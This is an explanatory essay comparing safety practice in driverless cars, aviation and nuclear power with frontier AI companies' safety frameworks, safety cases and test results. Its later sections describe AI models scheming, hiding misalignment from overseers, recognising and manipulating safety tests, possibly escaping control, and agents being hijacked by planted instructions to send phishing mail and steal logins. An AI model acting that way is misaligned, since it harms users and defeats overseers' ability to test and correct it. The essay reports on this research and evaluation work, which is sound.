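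That study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies must report minor scrapes that human drivers often don't, so the researchers read the companies' reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The result depends on the researchers' judgement, since they discarded 78 per cent of the public-road crashes they assessed. But they had no stake in Waymo's success, and they also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

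The two sources agree less well on San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only 35 per cent fewer crashes there, against 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The institute's figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. If San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes, human drivers will look safer than they are. In Austin, the institute found that Waymo did 4 per cent worse than human drivers, but the sample was small.

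Streetsblog USA also objects that human drivers set far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a careful driver might reasonably want a robotaxi to beat careful drivers. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data help address a related objection, that Waymo's cars are simply newer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment. The newer cars therefore explain very little of the gap. The study is not fully independent, because Waymo worked on it with the insurer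 Swiss Re.

Some differences in driving conditions remain, because Waymo cannot adjust its comparison for the time of day and its cities get little snow. Rising crash counts are still poor evidence against the company. Its crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the rate per mile fell.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human crashes. This method doesn't require mileage data, so the study can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Its results fit Waymo's especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do, but it does not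 extend to driverless cars in general, because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

### The 275 million miles nobody could borrow

Deaths are harder to judge, because human drivers cause so few of them per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the difficulty in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Suppose that human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and call this rate r. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as they are, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is

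P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet does no worse, this probability must be no more than 5 per cent. That happens when rn is about 3, so

n ≈ 3 / r = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles because a higher death rate is easier to match. At the original rate, a single death in the fleet raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

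Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure is based on the national death rate, which includes rural roads and motorways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths. Serious injuries are far more common, so assessing them takes fewer miles. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would be enough evidence of a lower rate.

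No earlier industry could supply these miles. Developers can learn how to look for danger from standards, safety cases and management systems, but they can't use a human driver's record to work out how often a particular piece of software will kill someone. An airline that buys a common type of aircraft benefits from the experience of everyone who has flown it, whereas a robotaxi company has to build up its own record, which may no longer apply once it changes the software.

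If none of the old record counts after a substantial change, each new version needs its own 275 million miles. Waymo reported in 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, each version would take about sixteen months to test, and the public would meanwhile share the road with unproven software. If all of the old record counts, a company could release a much worse version and still report a good average.

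Waymo's published figures pool all its versions. Waymo argues that recent miles weigh most because its fleet has grown, and about 37 per cent of the total does come from the first half of 2026. But a pooled average can hide a recent change for a long time. If a new version doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number over its first 10 million miles would rise only from about 0.1 to 0.2, and nobody would notice. A doubling of all injury crashes would be easier to see, because the expected number would rise from about seven to thirteen. Frequent minor crashes can therefore give an early warning, but only if the same fault also causes the serious ones, and the fault in Cruise's car appeared only in a rare and terrible situation.

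Waymo's answer is to assess each version before release and use the road record to check whether those assessments were sound. The record of earlier versions then gives some confidence in the process, but does not prove that the new software is safe. This is a reasonable way to use old evidence, and it has some support. Waymo says that its record held as it added airports and expanded around San Francisco, and that in Atlanta, a new city for it, its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Driving in snow would be a harder test of the process than these expansions.

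Simulation can replace some of the missing experience. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes by human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. In Gerschenkron's terms this is a substitute, since the company learns from deaths its cars did not cause. However, simulation covers only the situations someone thinks to simulate, and Waymo ran this test itself.

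Outside checks are still developing. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2024), from WMG at the University of Warwick, reported that forthcoming British and United Nations rules would draw on aviation's experience with safety management systems. In the United States, NHTSA opened an evaluation in January 2026 after a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB began its own investigation, as it had after the Tempe crash. The Santa Monica car was running Waymo's fifth-generation system, so any findings may have to be applied to a later one.

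IIHS considers current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not how far their cars drove or whether a human was supervising. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. A competitor with a worse record could withhold its mileage, and nobody outside the company could calculate its crash rate.

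## What leading AI companies have borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Companies that build general-purpose AI models have no comparable record for the harms that worry them most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They have therefore looked to older industries for ways to argue that a product is safe before experience can show it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and Google have also taken up the safety case, the kind of structured argument that the Emirates' nuclear regulator examined before it allowed anyone to build a reactor.

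### How a safety framework works

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the usual steps. The company first identifies how a model could contribute to severe harm and what abilities it would need. It calls the lowest sufficient level of ability a "critical capability level". For weapons of mass destruction, a model reaches this level if it gives people with modest resources enough help to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Google tests each new model before its first release. Because later versions may improve before the next full assessment, it also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the critical level. A model that reaches this threshold gets a closer assessment and usually more protection.

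Some of this protection is security, which keeps outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief could remove any safeguards built into the model. Safeguards against misuse of the model that Google runs include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Google's staff then estimate the remaining risk, and an internal body decides whether the company may release the model.

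*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI companies' safety levels to the safety integrity levels that engineers use in older industries, such as those in the car industry's ISO 26262 standard. The greater the risk, the more reliable the protection has to be. Industry-wide standards usually define the older levels, whereas each AI company defines its own. Aircraft engineers worry mainly about how a machine might fail, but AI companies also have to worry about what a model can do when it works. For example, a model that gets better at biology becomes more useful both to vaccine researchers and to poisoners.

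### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It paired levels of model capability with sets of safeguards, similar to how the NIH had paired types of gene-splicing experiment with levels of containment. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined the early levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined because it could not yet tell what protection much more capable models would need. OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its own framework in May 2024.

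Anthropic's first year under its own safety policy went fairly well. On the policy's web page, Anthropic admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but an airline that inspected an engine late could not extend the inspection interval on its own authority.

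In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content and block it. The company credits its policy with making such measures a requirement for launch. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary framework can compel a company to act, although it comes from the company itself. Safeguards also have to be kept working. According to a security blog's reading of a later company report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed.

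In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from July and no longer lists fixed controls for future models. It calls for a "strong argument" from developers that they have contained each danger. The dangers include known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, AI that speeds up AI research itself, and misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of goals that it grades itself on. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks and comparing that system with the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them.

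OpenAI still relies on the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026 it added a second document to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The older framework was tested that summer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A nuclear operator would rarely tell the public so quickly about a danger it had only failed to rule out.

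The thresholds themselves have proved hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. A boiler inspector in 1852 could read pressure off a gauge, but nobody has built such a gauge for the pace of AI research. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two judgments can both be true.

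### What a safety case is for

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and regulations in 1992 required them for offshore oil and gas installations. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain why safety cases spread. Traditionally, a company showed that its product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without examining the dangers of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer gives them convincing reasons to think otherwise. AI companies could learn this approach from published work without first having accidents of their own.

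A developer that divides the main claim into smaller ones, as Aurora does for its vehicles, also has to argue that the smaller claims together establish the main one, and to support the smallest with evidence such as test results. Engineers often draw the whole argument as a branching diagram so that a reviewer can find its weak points. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used one notation for such diagrams.

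Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, presents its argument about misaligned models as eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without anyone noticing. The third is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four smaller claims support the third, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, the way the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Much of the third claim depends on the first, because finding no sign of misalignment is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might be better at hiding things than it believes.

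Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of safety cases but left out most of the practice. Engineers maintain a safety case from the first design until they scrap the machine. Most AI versions cover only the decision to release a finished model, and their evidence that it is safe is that testers did not find it doing anything bad. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and testing is an additional check. The York researchers warn of "paper safety", where a safety case only confirms what a company has already decided to do.

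Google partly answers this criticism by promising to apply protections during training and to update its safety cases after release. But it requires a safety case only once a model has reached a critical level, when the model already exists. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator could question 9,000 pages of documents before construction began, when it could still ask for changes to the design.

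Safety cases also have doubters in the industries where they began. Buhl and colleagues, who recommend them for AI, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics, including Nancy Leveson, who has written about the history of boiler explosions, have objected that a safety case can give false assurance because it is very hard to write or review well.

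### A pump and a biology test

Suppose that a nuclear reactor loses outside power once in ten years and then needs at least one of two emergency pumps to keep its core cool. Suppose also that each pump fails to start once in a hundred attempts. These numbers are invented, but the method is standard. If the pumps fail independently, the expected rate at which the reactor loses all cooling is

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

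or once in 100,000 years. No reactor has run for that long, and none needs to. Engineers measure parts that fail often enough to count, and calculate the rare disaster from them. They also have to check whether the failures really are independent. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that stops both pumps, such as a flood, both will fail about once in a thousand attempts. The rate is then

0.1 per year × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

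which is ten times worse. As with the separately written programs that turned out to share mistakes, independence is where such a calculation is most likely to go wrong. But the operator can look for shared causes in maintenance records and in the layout of the building.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a comparable but purely illustrative case for an AI model. The developer has to show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such harm, even if somebody tries to use it that way. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, testers show that the model lacks them, and the developer leaves a margin for improvements after release.

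| Part of the case | Reactor | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The core loses all cooling less often than a set rate | The model causes mass deaths less often than a set rate |
| Argument | This requires a power cut and the failure of both pumps | This requires abilities that the model lacks |
| Evidence | Records of power cuts and pump tests | Scores on tests of those abilities |
| Getting from the evidence to a rate | Multiply the measured rates, allowing for shared causes | No equivalent |

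A low score shows that the model could not do certain tasks when certain testers asked. To turn that into a probability such as one in ten million, the developer would need to know how many people will try to make a weapon, how often the model's help would make the difference, and how likely the testers were to miss an ability. Nobody has the records needed to estimate these. The risk is also harder to estimate than the failure rate of a pump, because attackers look for questions that get past a safeguard. Developers can't wait for experience to supply the estimate, since the reasoning that gave 275 million miles for self-driving cars gives about 30 million years here.

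Anthropic describes risks in words where a reactor engineer would use numbers. In its risk report, it rates one danger as "very unlikely", another as "somewhat unlikely", and a third as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This is more honest than inventing figures, but a reader can't multiply these phrases to find out whether the total risk is acceptable.

Even the argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities is getting weaker. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either, since answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before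 they finish. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use the ability to do harm.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, weighing it against the benefits. Developers must then show that their products meet it, and outside inspectors check this at the start and repeatedly afterwards. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, and Özcan finds that they define both the thresholds and their promised responses to crossing them loosely.

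California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic notes with approval. But making companies publish their own limits is a much smaller step than setting limits for them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a release. A commentary on Google's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stricter security but finds that the policy also relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

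Companies can also inspect one another, as American nuclear operators do through INPO, the body they founded after Three Mile Island. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), a University of Oxford study, examines such voluntary efforts in nuclear power and aviation and concludes that groups of companies have been key to making both industries safer. It draws eight lessons for two young AI bodies, the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium around the US AI Safety Institute. An industry body has expertise that a new regulator lacks. The Emirates' regulator, for example, lacked it and hired foreign experts.

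INPO would be hard to copy, though. Its founders had just seen an accident at one company's plant discredit the whole industry. Most sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by letting people from other utilities inspect their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets. INPO also worked alongside a federal regulator that could close a plant. Without such a regulator, a company that dislikes the inspectors' verdict can ignore it. Anthropic wants independent reviewers for its risk reports but notes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such work.

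### The weakened pledges to pause

In the early frameworks, companies promised to stop development if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, which would have made up for some of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that tests AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

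In 2026 seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that these four companies had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". Several reviewers are known for their alarm about AI, and the panel relied largely on public documents. But the companies' own policies support the main finding, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

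One of Anthropic's reasons is that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. A single company may also be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections alone. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. It adds that governments have acted slowly, and that the ambiguous test results make it hard to persuade them to act faster. Google similarly argues in its framework that some protections do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

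This argument has some merit, but every company can use it at the same time. Google also considers a release more acceptable if other public models are equally capable and have weaker protections. An airline could not defend a worn engine by pointing to a competitor's worse one. China's aviation agency avoided the problem by banning all Chinese carriers from flying domestic routes after midnight, so that no airline lost passengers to a less careful rival. Voluntary frameworks can't impose a rule on every company in this way.

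Outsiders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any protection already in place. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. A critic in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic's employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on what other companies did. The promise was weak from the start, because Anthropic always called the policy revisable. Still, the critic is right that if Anthropic meant its promise to be conditional, it could have written it that way.

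The remaining commitments are conditional. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, or if all its close competitors have strong protections and it has yet to match them. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Few companies have committed in writing to borrow from their rivals. But a company seldom has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, so the promises to delay may rarely apply.

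*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the view that dropping the pledge meant Anthropic would never put safety before sales. However, the pause was Anthropic's own choice, and the company can also choose when to end it.

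Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. The legislation would also slow development at the frontier and limit how far AI can speed up its own improvement. Anthropic has already let in some evaluators voluntarily, which is the closest the company has come to the repeated inspections that Özcan found in older industries.

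### Can AI developers learn from failure?

Better inspectors and stricter laws would help only if inspectors have something reliable to inspect. The aviation and nuclear industries learned what to look for largely from failures, and researchers disagree about whether AI developers can do the same.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, regard AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers people can manage as they come to understand them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues against relying on nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, because it depends on a single chokepoint and can be defeated by one leak or one careless developer. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society. For example, hospitals can repair vulnerable software whichever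 model an attacker uses. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that nobody can foresee all of AI's effects, so institutions should learn to react quickly instead of trusting predictions. Wildavsky made much the same case for trial and error. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

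Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for misuse by many small attackers, where each failure does limited harm and shows defenders what to fix. Mechanics improved steamboats this way, one small repair at a time. But learning takes time, and Anthropic's laboratory trial could not keep up with the company's own models. A society that can withstand many frauds may also still be helpless against an engineered epidemic. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this is a reason to invest in defences now, because governments that neglect resilience will later have to take harsher, less effective measures. That is good advice whoever is right about the larger question, but it doesn't show that the defences will be ready in time.

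In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will not get to learn from the most important AI failure. They say developers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower them. The first system strong enough to do so would be in a new situation, however well earlier systems had behaved, and a mistake would leave nobody alive to investigate it. Developers would therefore have to succeed on the first attempt, using methods they had never been able to test under those conditions. Aviation offers no precedent for this, since even its worst crashes left people to investigate them and other pilots and aircraft to keep flying.

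Weaker AI systems may fail first and give warning. Researchers can also produce failures on purpose, as Anthropic did when it trained models to misbehave and the Franklin Institute did when it blew up boilers in a quarry. If abilities grow in small enough steps, there may be no single first attempt, because each attempt will differ only slightly from the last. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a boiler in a quarry bursts for the same reasons as one on a river, while an AI system that has become able to defeat its overseers differs from its predecessors in the one respect that matters. Whether the steps will be small is an open question. Anthropic's decision that it has met its research threshold is a reason to worry, because faster progress leaves less time to study each step before the next.

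A third view, compatible with either of these, is that there may be no mature technique to borrow for finding hidden or mistaken goals in a model. Unlike a pump under inspection, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited companies with trying to read models' internal workings and monitor their written reasoning, but judged these measures inadequate for a model capable enough to escape control.

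Older fields can help here, though more through their security practices than their engineering. Banks and intelligence agencies have long had to employ people whose motives they can't verify, so they divide up access, require a second person to approve important actions and keep records of who did what. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on developing its models and to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. Such controls can limit the damage a model does even if nobody knows its goals.

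But these controls depend on overseers understanding what they are checking, and Anthropic intends to use AI to search the logs. Its August risk report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. Asking Claude is sensible because it may spot errors, but a nuclear regulator would not accept a system's assessment of its own safety.

Methods for changing a model's goals are newer still. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reduced the rate of scheming (secretly working against the developers) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. This is a large improvement, but a model that had merely learned to recognise the tests could produce the same figures. The biologists at Asilomar also needed a safeguard that did not yet exist, and they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits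 in the meantime.

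## AI companies that entered late

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic worked out their safety practice while building the first powerful chatbots. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, Mistral in France and xAI in the United States started in 2023, when much of that practice had already been published. They caught up quickly in ability, but it is less clear that they caught up in safety.

### Months behind in ability

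The US government tests American and foreign models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). To put many models on one scale, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the probability of a model solving a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI (2026) fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, then rescaled them so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek's V4 Pro got 800. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

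A gap in points can be converted to a lag in months by looking up when American models first reached the same ability. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Z.ai, a Beijing company founded in 2019, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

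These figures depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models usually trail the best American ones by about eight months. Its figure is more believable because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. In the economists' model of catching up, a latecomer also ends up a fixed distance behind the leader. However, one newer result showing a six-month gap is not enough to tell whether this gap is fixed or shrinking.

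### Why nobody can give a lag in months for safety

In September 2025 CAISI reported its first tests of safeguards on a late entrant's models, those of DeepSeek. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it had tested, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material an AI agent reads to make it act against its user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. The gap in ability was much smaller. Even in programming and hacking, where DeepSeek trailed furthest, the best American model solved a little over 20 per cent more tasks.

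GLM-5.2's results nine months later were mixed.

- It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even under a jailbreak. But when CAISI set it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, without saying that the purpose was criminal, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.
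- None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI then had a program search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but not as long as the American models whose weights are secret.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

The lag in GLM-5.2's safeguards is hard to express in months. Ability has risen steadily, so a given ability score corresponds roughly to a date, but a safeguard score also depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. CAISI warns in its advice on hijacking tests that a system which resists known attacks may still fail against new ones. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that a DeepSeek model resisted 87 per cent of jailbreaks in tests by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI oversight tools, whereas DeepSeek's R1-0528 had resisted 6 per cent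 of CAISI's requests. The models were different, so DeepSeek may have improved, but Holistic AI may also have used weaker jailbreaks.

The single scale is also inadequate because safeguards against different dangers do not improve together. GLM-5.2 came fairly close to the American models on hijacking but not on biology. Averaging the two results would require deciding how many hijacked inboxes are as bad as one answered question about a pathogen.

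CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, including the separate programs that check requests and answers. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai uses on its own service. CAISI acknowledges that tests of that service might give different results. Its method is still reasonable, because a criminal can also download the model and retrain it to stop refusing. Z.ai will have this problem as long as it publishes the weights, even if it eventually matches every American safeguard.

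Some models may also behave better when they notice a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes experiments by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on a measure of this awareness. Leading developers have the same problem.

Later models have become better at hacking, and their safeguards have not clearly kept up. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. One exercise was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the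 network. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its tests of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The model was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

CAISI has a stake in these comparisons. The Trump administration told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". But CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and that it resisted attacks better than its Chinese rivals. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to report that. The British institute also took part in testing Kimi K3, which is some further reassurance.

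### Does lateness predict the grade?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies, whereas a safeguard test covers one model on one day. Outside experts reviewed evidence available up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and gave letter grades that convert to numbers from 0 to 4.3. The table shows each company's overall score and two of its six grades. The dates for Google and Meta are those of their AI laboratories.

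| Company | Founded | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 2013 | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | F |

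The three youngest companies have the three lowest scores, and they come from three different continents. Across all nine companies, the rank correlation between a later founding and a lower score is about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few companies, this could easily be chance. The result also depends heavily on which dates are used. Alibaba Cloud was founded in 2009 but released its first Qwen chatbot in 2023, and using the later date raises the correlation to about 0.7.

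No simple rule links a company's age to its score, because Anthropic has the highest score and only the companies founded in 2023 are younger. Although Anthropic was a new company, its founders brought experience from OpenAI, where several of them had helped build the leading models. The Emirates had similarly brought in experience by hiring foreign nuclear regulators.

Experienced staff can't be the whole explanation. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and xAI recruited from several leading laboratories, yet both companies rank near the bottom. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and from the start they presented their company as one that would take the dangers more seriously. According to the Index, Mistral's leaders consistently play those dangers down. This suggests that the late entrants with low scores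 mostly had the people they needed but chose to assign them to other work.

The scores also partly measure how much a company publishes. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and it can't verify what companies say about themselves. Answering its questionnaire is one of the 37 indicators, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. As a campaigning group, the Institute may also give more credit to companies that talk about AI's dangers the way it does.

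The "current harms" grade is a partial check on this, because it relies more on how models score on safety tests and less on company documents. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta on it and just below OpenAI and Google. The grade also covers privacy, past incidents and military work, so it doesn't measure the models alone. Even so, the gap between these two Chinese companies and the American leaders seems smaller in what their models do than in how the companies assess and govern them. The three companies from 2023 do badly on both measures.

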